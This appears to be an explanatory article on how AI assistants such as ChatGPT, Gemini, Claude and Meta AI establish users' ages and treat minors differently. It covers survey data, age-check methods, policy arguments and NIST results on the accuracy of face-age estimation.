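# Age checks and different treatment of minors in general-purpose AI assistants

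## Why an AI assistant would need to know a user's age

A general-purpose assistant is a chatbot that helps with any task a user brings to it, such as explaining an equation, drafting a letter, planning a diet or talking through a quarrel. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Meta AI. Companion apps instead offer a character or a partner to talk to, although some people use general-purpose assistants for company too. Adults and minors (people under 18) use the same assistants, so AI companies and lawmakers have to decide whether both groups should get the same answers. If the answers should differ, someone has to work out which users are minors. Age assurance means any method of doing that, from asking for a birth date to checking a passport.

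A company needs to know its users' ages only if it has a rule that depends on age. Anthropic has the simplest such rule, which is that only adults may use Claude. OpenAI and Meta admit teenagers and give them a teen version, meaning the settings, instructions, filters and features that an assistant applies to accounts classed as belonging to minors. A company could avoid age checks by giving every user a version fit for a child, but this would hold adults to a child's limits. Under British data protection rules, a service that children are likely to use must either treat all its users as children or find a reliable way to tell children from adults (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*).

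### How many minors use assistants

The newest figures come from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), for which the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of these children, 67% had used an AI chatbot. The share rose with age, from 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds to 71% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 77% of 16- and 17-year-olds. When every kind of AI is counted, 86% had used it, but that includes the summaries that search engines put above their results, which a child can see without looking for them. Asked which AI they used most, 40% of the children named ChatGPT and 24% named one of Google's tools.

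For the Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. They found that 64% used chatbots, and about three in ten did so every day. The higher numbers from March 2026 do not measure half a year's growth, because the two surveys drew different samples and asked different questions. Both surveys indicate that most American teenagers use these products.

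Much of this use is ordinary. In the Pew survey, 57% of teenagers had used a chatbot to look for information, 54% to get help with schoolwork and 47% for fun. Only 12% had sought emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media found more personal use, though it counted only children who already use AI. Of these, 57% had asked about their health or body, and 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems. Most children in the survey would still take a health question to an adult first, but 12% of all those surveyed, and 27% of daily AI users, would go to a chatbot before an adult.

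Of the children who had used chatbots, 17% said that one had told or shown them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age, and only a third of that group had told a trusted adult about the most recent time it happened. Parents often don't know that their children use chatbots. McClain and colleagues found that 64% of teenagers said they used them, but only about half of parents said their teenager did.

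Companies commonly set a minimum age of 13, but 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds, the youngest group, have used a chatbot. They may not all have entered a false birth date, since some assistants work without an account and a child can borrow a parent's.

### Four ways to establish an age

Self-declaration means the user states an age and nobody checks it. Common examples are the birth date a website asks for at sign-up and the box to tick beside "I am 18 or over".

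Age verification determines a user's age from an authoritative record, such as an identity document or a bank's records. For example, a user might upload a photo of their passport.

Age estimation uses physical traits, usually the face and sometimes the voice. The user takes a selfie, and software estimates their age without identifying them.

Age inference means guessing a user's age from their behaviour. A user who asks for help with eighth-grade algebra at four o'clock every weekday, and doesn't use the assistant during school hours, is probably a pupil. The method's weakness is that a tutor might show the same pattern.

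The companies use these terms differently. In *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens*, Brooks (2025) uses "age estimation" for a Google model that works from a user's searches and the categories of video they watch on YouTube, which is age inference in the terms used above. OpenAI calls its own version "age prediction". The difference between estimation and inference matters in practice because estimation needs a camera and a user who agrees to face it, whereas inference can run in the background on data the company already holds.

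Lueks and colleagues make the same distinction between verification, estimation and inference, and they add parental control and consent as a separate approach, in which an adult answers for the child. An assistant can also get a user's age from an app store. New laws in certain US states require app stores to verify users' ages and pass the information to app developers. According to Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction*, the Claude mobile app blocks anyone the store has identified as under 18. The store's age may be one that a parent entered when setting up a family account. Anthropic cannot correct it if it is wrong, so the user has to contact Apple or Google.

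In practice, the companies use these methods in sequence. The user first declares an age, the company then infers an age from the account, and anyone who disputes the result can appeal through estimation or verification. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an adult whom the system has placed in the teen version can leave it by submitting a live selfie or a government document to an outside company, Persona. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* describes a similar sequence with a different company, Yoti, but Anthropic takes the harsher first step of disabling the account, which it restores if the user passes the check. Because the stricter checks reach only the people whom inference has flagged, a 15-year-old who claims to be 20 and writes like a 20-year-old may never face them.

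### The missed minor and the misflagged adult

With any of these methods, the system can mistakenly treat a minor as an adult (a missed minor) or an adult as a minor (a misflagged adult).

*ChatGPT for Teens*, an autumn 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, reports the first error. Testers registered ChatGPT accounts with adult ages and used them over many days. The accounts never moved to the teen version, even when the testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it in its reply. This shows that the error happens even in a case that looks easy. It doesn't show how often, because the testers were working through test prompts on their own accounts, and a real teenager's account has a longer and different history.

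An adult wrongly flagged as a minor can keep using ChatGPT with the teen limits on, but loses access to Claude until Yoti confirms their age. In both cases, the adult usually has to show their face or an identity document to regain full access, so the stricter checks reduce the privacy of adults who did nothing to prompt them.

The two errors, missing minors and misflagging adults, trade off against each other. A system that infers age produces something like a score, and the company has to choose the score at which an account counts as a minor's. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to minors, and the company picks a cut-off that catches 90 of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the 900 adults. The system misses ten minors and puts 45 adults in the teen version, where they make up a third of the accounts. A stricter cut-off might catch 95 of the minors and flag 10%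 of the adults. That would halve the number of missed minors to five but double the number of misflagged adults to 90, almost half of the accounts in the teen version. These numbers are invented, but wherever adults greatly outnumber minors, even a small error rate among adults means that many people are misflagged.

A company also has to decide what to do when it can't tell a user's age. Google applies its protective settings to the accounts of known children and teenagers, and to accounts where it isn't confident that the user is old enough. This misflags more adults but misses fewer minors.

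Adults wrongly given teen limits are more likely to complain than teenagers wrongly given the adult version, who mostly have no reason to object. Yet correcting the error may depend on the teenager. When ChatGPT wrongly concludes that a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's has turned 18, the teenager can report the mistake and verify their age, but the parent cannot do it for them. A company that counted only appeals would therefore find many misclassified adults and hardly any misclassified minors, whatever the real proportions.

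### The age rules of four assistants

Meta AI differs slightly from the others because it sits inside social networks and uses the ages on their accounts. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, reports that Meta bars children under 13 from Instagram and Facebook and uses AI to look for them. Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, say that Meta also applies its teen protections to users who claim to be adults if it suspects they are teenagers. According to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, teenagers under these protections get the ordinary assistant with stricter limits and cannot use the AI characters that Meta offers to adults.

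| Assistant | Minimum age | Teen version | How age is established | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13 | Yes, ChatGPT for Teens | Stated age, then age inference; selfie or identity document to leave the teen version | OpenAI; Youth AI Safety Institute |
| Gemini | 13 or the local equivalent; younger if a parent allows it, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK; 18 for work accounts | No separate product; extra filters for signed-in minors | Birthday on the Google account, then age inference; payment card or identity document to correct it | Google; Google; Google |
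| Claude | 18, or the local age of consent to the service if that is higher | No | User confirms being 18 or over; Anthropic disables accounts that show signs of a minor; selfie, identity document or Yoti's app to regain access; app-store age in some US states | Anthropic; Anthropic |
| Meta AI | 13 on Instagram and Facebook | Yes, stricter limits and no AI characters | Birthday on the account, then age inference | Mosseri and Wang; Meta; PPC Land |

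Age rules that depend on an account don't apply to a child who is signed out. Google, for example, lets people use some features of the Gemini website without signing in, but says its extra filters are for minors who are signed in to their accounts. A 12-year-old who uses the site signed out still gets the filters that apply to everyone, but not the additional ones, because there is no account age to trigger them.

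The Youth AI Safety Institute describes ChatGPT's teen version as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers (programs that sort messages into categories) and interface features that OpenAI switches on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to teenagers.

### From birth dates to teen versions, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 makers of AI assistants mostly relied on users to state their own age or left the matter to schools. That October Google (2024) let school administrators in a list of countries turn on Gemini for students aged 13 and over. Google says in *A conversation on smarter and safer age assurance for Europe* that it has used age inference in Europe since 2020 on users who declare themselves adults. In July 2025 Brooks announced that age inference would come to a small set of American users. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT that September, when deaths and lawsuits were putting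 chatbot makers under pressure. It began to roll out age inference on January 20, 2026, as Panzer (2026) reported in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*. Three days later Meta said that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide, including for self-declared adults whom it suspected of being younger. In May Meta extended its age inference to Instagram in the European Union and Brazil and to Facebook in the United States. On August 18 OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) brought the company's protections for minors together under one name, with new study tools and alerts for parents. Google's latest plan goes further than a teen version. According to CNA's *Google turns off AI for schoolchildren by default* (2026), the company said in November that it would turn AI off by default for schoolchildren, beginning in the United States, but had not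 set a date.

### From an age signal to an effect on a young person

All of these measures depend on the same causal chain. If a 14-year-old asks ChatGPT how to get through the day on one meal, OpenAI's system first needs an age signal, such as the birth date on the account or a pattern in its use. The system then has to use that signal to decide to treat the account as a minor's. That decision has to change the answer, for instance by holding back advice that promotes unhealthy dieting. Finally, the changed answer has to have some effect on the teenager, who might eat lunch, speak to a parent, or close the window and ask another chatbot the same question.

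Any of these steps can fail. If the account has a false birth date and nothing about how it is used suggests a young user, the teen version never switches on. If it does switch on but the filter fails to recognise the question, the 14-year-old gets the same answer as an adult. A more careful answer may not help if the teenager ignores it, and it could do harm if it ends the only conversation in which the subject had come up. A low error rate for an age check is evidence about the signal and the decision, but the answer and its effect need separate evidence.

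## Should an assistant treat minors differently?

An age check is justified only if an assistant should respond differently depending on the user's age. People who build, study and criticise AI assistants disagree about whether it should, and they defend four policies: the same behaviour for everyone, one teen version for all minors, several versions for different age bands, and no service for anyone under 18. Much of the argument draws on adolescent psychology and children's rights under international law.

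### The developmental argument

In June 2025 the American Psychological Association (APA), the largest professional body for psychologists in the United States, advised that AI for adolescents should differ from AI for adults. Its recommendations included age-appropriate default settings, less persuasive design, human oversight and rigorous testing (Kaminske, *AI and Adolescent Well-Being*). The APA's chief of psychology, Prinstein, explained the reasoning to a US Senate subcommittee that September (*Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025).

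The brain regions behind emotion and the craving for attention and approval mature quickly when puberty begins, but the prefrontal cortex, which handles impulse control, planning and weighing risks, does not fully mature until the mid-20s. In between, teenagers badly want approval and are less able to hold back from seeking it. Much of that approval comes from peers, and Prinstein's evidence includes a 2016 study of how adolescents respond to likes on social media. A chatbot that agrees and praises at any hour offers approval that teenagers don't have to work for. Prinstein fears a cycle in which a teenager who finds friendships hard retreats to the chatbot, gets less practice with people and then finds friendships even harder.

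Hardly any of this research is about AI. The findings on the brain come from work on people and social media, as does the finding that teenagers who get on well with their peers have less anxiety, depression and substance abuse over the next forty years. Applying these findings to assistants assumes that teenagers respond to a chatbot's praise much as they would to a classmate's, and Prinstein cites no experiment that tests this. The testimony's warnings about attachment, the bond between a young child and a caregiver, concern toddlers with talking toys. For teenagers, the APA's worry is closer to misplaced trust. *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being* (Gallagher, 2025) quotes the APA's advisory as saying that young people are likely to have "heightened trust" in AI characters, particularly those that present themselves as friends or mentors.

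The evidence on AI itself is thin. Prinstein reports that adolescents who use AI for companionship tend to be lonelier and have worse mental health. The studies behind this looked at one point in time, so they can't show whether chatbots made the teenagers lonely or the loneliness came first. The reference given is an unpublished manuscript about young adults. Prinstein also says that children are more likely to trust information from AI than from their parents and teachers, but judging by their titles, the two works cited are about social media use and early childhood education. UNICEF's *AI for children* says evidence is lacking on how AI affects children's social, emotional and cognitive development, and the APA, in its own advisory, calls for long-term studies and for research that could establish causes.

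Prinstein argues that decades of research on adolescents are enough to act on. That research is a reasonable basis for precautions that have few downsides, such as training an assistant not to claim that it has feelings, but a weaker basis for shutting teenagers out of a product that most of them use for information and schoolwork.

The line at 18 comes from law, not biology. Prinstein places adolescence between about ages 10 and 25, so the argument about the prefrontal cortex also applies to a 22-year-old university student.

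The APA also now works with OpenAI. It reviewed an early draft of OpenAI's written principles for users under 18, and in August 2026 OpenAI announced a joint programme of work in *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026). The advisory and the testimony came before both, but the APA made its later comments on ChatGPT as OpenAI's partner.

### Protection, information and privacy

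The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child uses the phrase "evolving capacities" for the way children gradually gain competence, understanding and independence. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which oversees the treaty, applied the idea to digital services in *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children’s rights*. The committee points out that competence develops unevenly. A 15-year-old may be good at spotting a false news story but bad at noticing flattery.

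The committee wants states to protect children from harmful content, secure their access to information and respect their privacy. These aims conflict in practice. For example, a company that wants to keep advice on extreme dieting away from 14-year-olds has to find out who is 14, which reduces its users' privacy. If it collects less data, it has to filter more broadly, and a pupil writing a biology essay on starvation may get no help. Alerting parents may bring help to a child in danger, but it also reveals what the child asked in confidence, and a child who expects that may stop asking.

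The general comment sets limits on how a state or company may settle these conflicts. Content controls should block only harmful material and never restrict access to information. Restrictions on expression must be lawful, necessary and proportionate, and children should hear the reasons for them in language they understand. Age-based systems should collect as little data as possible. The committee warns that careless monitoring may keep a child from reaching a helpline.

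This fits some of the four policies better than others, but doesn't single one out. The committee calls for robust age verification for products that are illegal for children to own or use, such as weapons, drugs or gambling. A general-purpose assistant isn't in that class. The committee also says that excluding children from digital services can amount to discrimination. The *UNCRC General comment No. 25 Fifth Anniversary Joint Letter* (2026) from 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, asks states to protect everyone under 18 while recognising their evolving capacities. That points towards admitting minors on adjusted terms. The general comment predates ChatGPT, but according to 5Rights Foundation's *Children are not test subjects*, the committee has since endorsed a joint statement by UN agencies and other bodies on AI and the rights of the child.

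### The same behaviour for everyone

Zhang Renwen, who teaches communication at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, wants the safety filters meant for young people to be the default for all users. The proposal, reported in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* (Koh, 2026), is based on the argument that harmful conversations also affect adults. Fortune (2026) notes that adults form unhealthy relationships with AI too, although teenagers can be particularly vulnerable. A single standard also needs no age check, so users don't have to upload a passport.

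Applying the rules for teenagers to everyone would restrict adults' freedom. *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025), by OpenAI's chief executive, gives the example of an adult who wants help with a short story that depicts a suicide. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to help that adult but refuse a teenager who asks for the same thing. A single set of rules for all ages would either deny the adult this help or also give it to a 13-year-old.

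Supporters can reply that many protections take almost nothing away from adults. A 40-year-old in a crisis also benefits from a hotline number, and few adults need an assistant that flatters them or claims to miss them. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, similarly recommends regulating design features rather than content. This reply works for behaviour that is bad for people of any age, but not for the short story, which is fine for one user and possibly dangerous for another.

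### One teen version

OpenAI and Meta chose a single set of stricter rules for teenagers. This approach lets minors keep most of what makes an assistant useful. In OpenAI's launch announcement for ChatGPT for Teens, a mathematics teacher in Miami says that not every student has someone at home who can help with homework. OpenAI chose that quotation, but the point is valid without it. On the day of the launch, Torney and Radesky of Common Sense Media wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that separate, age-appropriate versions are "the right direction", though they had not yet been able to test ChatGPT for Teens.

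Critics fear that the name "ChatGPT for Teens" will reassure parents whether or not the protections work. In August 2026 the experts interviewed for Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* all wanted extensive independent testing before anyone recommended the product. Robbie Torney, who leads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, said OpenAI had published no error rates for its age inference. Josh Golin, who runs Fairplay, a non-profit that campaigns for a safer internet for children, complained that nothing holds the company to account and that its earlier restrictions on suicide, violence and drug use either failed or wore off. Meetali Jain of the legal group Tech Justice Law similarly argued that nobody can hold OpenAI to its promises if it polices itself (So, 2026, *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*).

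OpenAI addresses the concern about missed minors by applying the teen version whenever it isn't confident of a user's age. A broader defence is that teenagers already use ChatGPT and would otherwise get the adult version. Even an imperfect filter is an improvement on that, unless parents who trust the label stop paying attention.

### Several age bands

A single teen version applies the same rules to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. Kaminske notes that advice suited to a 12-year-old may not suit a 16-year-old. The APA's chief executive, Arthur Evans, asks developers to protect younger users more strictly, in a statement included in OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). The UN committee's idea of evolving capacities also supports treating younger and older teens differently. OpenAI's principles nonetheless treat ages 13 to 17 as one group. Google makes one further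 distinction by requiring a parent's permission for children under 13.

Using more age bands requires knowing users' ages more precisely. If the only cutoff is 18, a one-year error matters only for users close to 18, but with cutoffs at 13, 16 and 18, it also matters for users close to 13 and 16. It is hard to tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old by their conversations, so a company would have to collect more data or ask for documents that many teenagers don't have. Even with correct birth dates, the bands would be a poor guide to maturity, which varies a great deal among children of the same age.

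However, mistakes between neighbouring bands do less damage. A 15-year-old who gets the settings for 16 gets slightly freer answers but keeps the main protections. A company could accept the age a teenager states, or let a parent choose the band, and use stricter checks only to establish whether someone is 18, though teenagers would have an obvious reason to add a year or two. Neither Kaminske nor Evans specifies which answers should change at which age, and until someone does, it is hard to tell whether bands would be worth the trouble.

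### No access under 18

On October 7, 2026, Common Sense Media called on OpenAI to bar minors from ChatGPT, as Anthropic already does with Claude, until OpenAI can show that its protections work. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes the demand, which followed tests in which some safeguards worked and others failed. Common Sense Media rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for children and told OpenAI to stop marketing it to them. It argues that the company should show that a product is safe for teenagers before offering it to them. This is compatible with Torney and Radesky's August endorsement of the idea of a teen version, because the October demand concerns one product's performance.

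The companion industry offers a precedent for treating minors differently. Koh notes that Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, has banned open-ended chats for under-18s since 2025. The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry's *AI Chatbots* (2026) tells parents that AI companions are not safe for children and advises them to consider removing access. That warning is about software that plays a friend or partner, so it lends less support to keeping a 16-year-old away from an AI algebra tutor.

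Opponents of excluding minors say it takes away good uses of assistants and sends children somewhere worse. Koh expects users to move to whichever chatbots have the fewest restrictions unless every company applies the same checks. UNICEF's *Age Restrictions Alone Won’t Keep Children Safe Online* (2025) raises similar concerns about social media, warning that bans may backfire and that social media is a lifeline for some isolated children. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said children can easily get around bans and may end up in less monitored spaces, according to NE Herald's *Banning kids from social media won't solve the problem*. The point about evasion applies well to assistants, but the point about isolation applies less well, because a teenager who loses an assistant loses a source of help but not contact with friends.

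Teenagers can evade a teen version as easily as an 18+ rule, as a defender of that rule can point out. A 15-year-old whom the system takes for an adult gets the adult version under either policy. The policies differ for the minors the system recognises, who get a limited assistant if there is a teen version and none under an 18+ rule. The choice therefore depends partly on whether a limited assistant is better for those teenagers than whatever they would use instead, and neither camp offers a measurement of that. An 18+ rule also gives teenagers a stronger reason to lie, since a 15-year-old who gives a true birth date gets a usable product from OpenAI and nothing from Anthropic. It may therefore cause the system to miss more minors.

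### A 16-year-old asks for help

Many young people now take private matters to chatbots. A 16-year-old might ask an assistant how the contraceptive pill works, how people know whether they are gay, and what to do about a father who hits her. RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026) reports that the share of young people using chatbots for mental health advice rose from about one in eight to about one in five within a year. UNICEF (2026) estimates, from data on ten countries, that more than 2 million children, about one in ten of those who have used AI, turn to it for advice about worries. The Jed Foundation's *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support* explains that some find this easier than approaching an adult or waiting for an appointment.

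If the assistant gives everyone the adult version, she gets full answers about contraception and sexuality, and her parents aren't told. It may answer the question about her father less well. Unless she mentions her age, it may advise her as it would an adult who can move out and rent a flat, when she needs a child-protection service. If everyone gets the teen version, she gets only the answers its filters allow, and a filter that blocks information about contraception along with pornography withholds that information from adults too.

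With a separate teen version, the assistant has the information it needs to direct her to help for minors. OpenAI's restrictions cover explicit sexual content and romantic roleplay, so the assistant could still give a factual answer about the pill, provided the filter can distinguish it from restricted content. The danger is that OpenAI sends alerts about self-harm and eating disorders to parents with linked accounts. If she adds that she wants to die, the alert might go to the man who hits her. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, supports the alerts on eating disorders because treatment works best with the family involved, but told Engadget that some parents contribute to the problem. The UN committee goes further and says that a child's privacy may be vital where the parents are the threat.

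Age bands would let the assistant answer a 16-year-old more fully about sex than a 12-year-old. But a 12-year-old who asks about pregnancy may need an answer more urgently than a 16-year-old does, and a child who is afraid of a parent needs help at any age.

When a 16-year-old tells an assistant her age, she gives it information it needs to help her. On an 18+ service, that information is also treated as a reason to end the conversation and gives the company grounds to close her account. She may then go to a school nurse or a helpline, which could serve her better than any chatbot, or she may open another account and leave out her age.

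The UN committee's position supports her access to information more clearly than her access to a chatbot. The committee wants children to have confidential health information and counselling, and it would exempt online counselling services from parental consent requirements. But it expects trained people to provide these services under regulated oversight, and a general-purpose assistant is not such a service.

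### Freer answers for adults

Separate rules for minors also benefit adults, because a company can then give adults more freedom. OpenAI's internal phrase is "Treat our adult users like adults". Altman says that ChatGPT shouldn't flirt much by default but should do so if an adult asks. Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash* reports that in October 2025 he admitted tight content rules had made ChatGPT less useful or enjoyable for many people, and said he planned to permit more, including erotica, as age checks took effect that December. Altman concedes that asking adults for identity documents compromises their privacy, but he thinks the tradeoff is worthwhile.

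Mistakes about a user's age become more serious as the adult and teen versions become more different. If they differ only in tone, a minor mistaken for an adult comes to little harm. If the adult version includes erotica, the same mistake gives erotica to a 14-year-old, and an adult mistaken for a minor also loses more. Torney told Engadget that, according to press reports, OpenAI held back its erotica features partly because its system wasn't correctly identifying enough teenagers.

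Lim Sun Sun, a professor of communication at Singapore Management University, would make age checks mandatory for chatbots that young people use, so that companies take more responsibility. Zhang would start with safer defaults for everyone. A company could combine the two by giving all users the protective settings and asking for proof of age only from adults who want to switch them off. Most adults would then never have to prove their age, but the rest would have to show their face or a passport to write about suicide or sex, subjects that many people would rather not have linked to their names.

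## Checking age from documents, faces and voices

Adults who want to leave ChatGPT's teen version show an identity document or take a selfie. The document gives a birth date, but the checker has to confirm that it is real and belongs to the user. If the user takes a selfie, software estimates their age from their face. Software can also estimate age from a voice, which matters for children who talk to an assistant before they can type well.

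### A document check, step by step

ChatGPT users start the check by uploading a photograph of an identity document to Persona. OpenAI accepts passports, driver's licences, national identity cards and some other government documents, depending on the country. The document must be valid and legible, and the photograph must show a full name, a date of birth and a clear picture of the face. Users may cover the identity number.

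Software then looks for signs of forgery. It can compare the layout and typeface with genuine documents from the same issuer, and look for traces of editing around the picture or birth date. On a passport, it can also test the check digits in the two lines of code on the photo page, which are calculated from the birth date and other fields. If a forger changes only the year of birth, a check digit will usually be wrong. However, a single photograph can't show how a hologram changes when the card tilts, or what is on a passport's chip.

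The third step checks that the document belongs to the user. The user takes a live selfie, and face recognition software compares it with the photo on the document. This should stop a 15-year-old from using a parent's driving licence, though the use of an older sibling's may be harder to detect.

A user could fake the selfie, for example by holding up a printed photograph or another phone playing a video. A liveness check tries to tell a real face from a copy. Some systems ask the user to turn their head, while others look for the flatness or screen patterns of a copied image.

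Finally, the checking company reports the result. OpenAI says it receives a date of birth or an age estimate from Persona, but not the document or selfie, which Persona deletes within seven days.

Some users skip part of this sequence. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a selfie, a document or both, and people who can't take a selfie may use a document alone. Without a selfie to compare with the document's picture, the check shows only that the user has access to an adult's document, and many 15-year-olds have access to a parent's passport. A minor mistaken for an adult this way could stay misclassified, because OpenAI stops running age inference on an account once its owner has verified an age.

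When every step works, a document check can tell someone who turned 18 yesterday from someone who turns 18 tomorrow, which no estimate from a face can do.

### How software estimates an age from a face

Developers train a neural network on photographs of people whose ages they know, adjusting the network's settings until its estimates come close to the true ages. The trained network takes a photograph of a new face and returns an estimated age, such as 36.4 years. Unlike face recognition, age estimation requires only one photograph and no name, and the company can delete the photograph as soon as it has the estimate.

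The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error. For each photograph, take the difference between the estimated and actual age, ignore whether it is positive or negative, and average the results:

mean absolute error = (1/N) × Σ |estimated age − actual age|

where N is the number of photographs. Suppose the software takes a 17-year-old for 19, a 20-year-old for 17 and a 30-year-old for 31. The errors are two, three and one years, so the mean absolute error is two years.

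Mean absolute error doesn't show the direction of the errors. Software that overestimates every teenager's age by two years has the same mean absolute error as software that underestimates it by two years, but the first lets many more minors through. For an age limit, the more useful figures are the share of minors who pass, called the false positive rate, and the share of adults who fail, called the false negative rate.

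Estimates also vary between photographs of the same person. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), the main published test of this software, included 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily in much the same pose since 2000. The estimate changed by an average of about one to three years from one day to the next, depending on the software. The first six programs tested also nearly always overestimated his age, often by around five years. In a one-minute video of one of the researchers, the estimates shifted when he talked, smiled or frowned, and tended to be higher while he wore thick-rimmed glasses.

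These two kinds of error let different teenagers through. A 17-year-old whose estimates fall just short of the pass mark may pass on a second or third attempt in different light, while one whose age the software always estimates at 25 will pass on the first attempt.

### Setting the pass mark above the legal age

Because age estimates are imprecise, companies often set a buffer age above the legal age. For a legal age of 18, a common buffer age is 25. Anyone estimated to be 25 or older passes, and everyone else has to prove their age another way, usually with a document.

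To illustrate the effect, suppose that age estimates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the person's true age, with a standard deviation of 2.5 years. The mean absolute error is then about two years.

With a pass mark of 18, a user aged exactly 17 passes if the estimate is at least one year too high. One year is 0.4 standard deviations, so this happens about 34% of the time. With a pass mark of 25, the estimate would have to be at least eight years too high, or 3.2 standard deviations, which happens less than 0.1% of the time. But with the higher pass mark, a 22-year-old passes only if the estimate is at least three years too high, so about 88% of 22-year-olds have to take a second check.

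| Pass mark | 17-year-olds who pass | 22-year-olds sent to a second check | 30-year-olds sent to a second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 34% | 5% | almost none |
| 21 | 5% | 34% | almost none |
| 25 | 0.07% | 88% | 2% |

*Illustrative figures, assuming normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 years.*

A higher pass mark therefore burdens mostly young adults. With a pass mark of 25, nearly every 18-year-old needs a second check despite being old enough.

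### What NIST's tests found

Real software lets through many more 17-year-olds than this example suggests. The best evidence comes from an evaluation that Hanaoka and colleagues run at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. The evaluation is open indefinitely, and developers can submit new software every four months. NIST runs the programs on its own computers, using photographs that the developers don't have. This makes the results independent of the companies, though some programs are prototypes that may differ from what customers get.

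NIST's evaluation uses about 11.5 million photographs from government files that record each person's age. The four sets are visa photographs from US consulates in Mexico, American police mugshots, portraits from US immigration offices, and webcam pictures from border crossings. By August 2025 the evaluation covered 33 programs. On the visa photographs, which NIST had also used in 2014, the lowest mean absolute error had fallen from 4.3 years to 2.6, but nine of the 33 programs did worse than the best one from 2014.

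For people aged 18 to 24 in the immigration office portraits, the mean absolute error ranged from 2.2 years for the best program to 5.9 for the worst. The best result is close to the two years in the illustrative example. But with a pass mark of 25, even the program that passed the fewest 17-year-olds passed 1.9% of them, nearly 30 times the 0.07% in the example. Some of these teenagers were almost 18, but that accounts for little of the difference, since the bell curve gives only 0.13% at seventeen and a half. Very large overestimates are evidently more common than a bell curve implies.

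The median program passed 7.8% of 17-year-olds. The table shows four of the 33 programs, using Hanaoka and colleagues' figures for the immigration office portraits. The results for minors weight both sexes and six regions of birth equally, and the last column does the same for every year of age from 18 to 71.

| Developer | 14-year-olds who pass at 25 | 16-year-olds who pass at 25 | 17-year-olds who pass at 25 | Pass mark needed to pass about 1% of 17-year-olds or fewer | Adults who fail at 25 |
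|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 26 | 14.0% |
| Regula | 0.1% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 26 | 12.6% |
| Yoti | 1.0% | 3.9% | 6.7% | 30 | 9.2% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu | 24.6% | 44.4% | 52.2% | 36 | 4.8% |

The software is much better at stopping 14-year-olds than 17-year-olds. The programs in this table that miss the fewest minors also turn away the most adults, though mostly young ones. Ages 18 to 24 make up 13% of the years from 18 to 71, so a failure rate of 14% is roughly what we would expect if the software sent almost every adult under 25 to a second check and hardly anyone older. An assistant whose adult users are younger would send a larger share of them to a second check.

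Yoti's row is relevant to Claude because Anthropic uses Yoti for its age checks. Persona, which handles ChatGPT's selfie check, isn't among the developers in the August 2025 results, so the results include no error rate for that check.

Picture quality also matters. Immigration offices use proper lighting and a plain background, whereas the border pictures come from cheap webcams, often with a bright background or a turned head. With the pass mark set at an estimated age of 25, Yoti's program passed 0.8% of boys aged 14 to 17 in the office portraits and 7.7% in the border pictures. For girls, the rates were 5.6% and 19.7%. A bedroom selfie probably falls between the two, since modern phones have better cameras than border posts but nobody arranges the lighting.

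NIST has since tested newer programs. *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, an article on the trade news site Biometric Update, reports that the lowest false positive rate at a pass mark of 25 in the May 2026 results was 1.7%, for software from Dermalog. The article doesn't give the ages this rate covers, so it can't be compared directly with the 1.9% for 17-year-olds. It also reports that average errors and the gaps between demographic groups were shrinking among the newest programs.

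### Differences by sex, region of birth and skin tone

Most programs are more likely to mistake a girl for an adult than to mistake a boy for one. In the results up to August 2025, 30 of the 33 programs passed a larger share of girls than of boys aged 14 to 17 when the pass mark was an estimated age of 25.

Region of birth also makes a large difference, but the pattern varies by program. Software from Innovatrics passed 22% of 17-year-old girls born in West Africa, 1.4% of those born in East Asia and no boys born in Eastern Europe. One of Dermalog's older programs passed 31% of 17-year-old girls born in Eastern Europe and 14% of those born in West Africa. These estimates are rough because the groups of 17-year-olds had only 316 to 1,563 photographs each. Hanaoka and colleagues expect programs to differ in this way because developers train on their own collections of photographs, and software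 tends to do worse on groups that are scarce in its training collection.

The gap also appears in average errors. For people aged 14 to 30, *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) reports mean absolute errors from 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe to 3.3 years for women born in East Africa.

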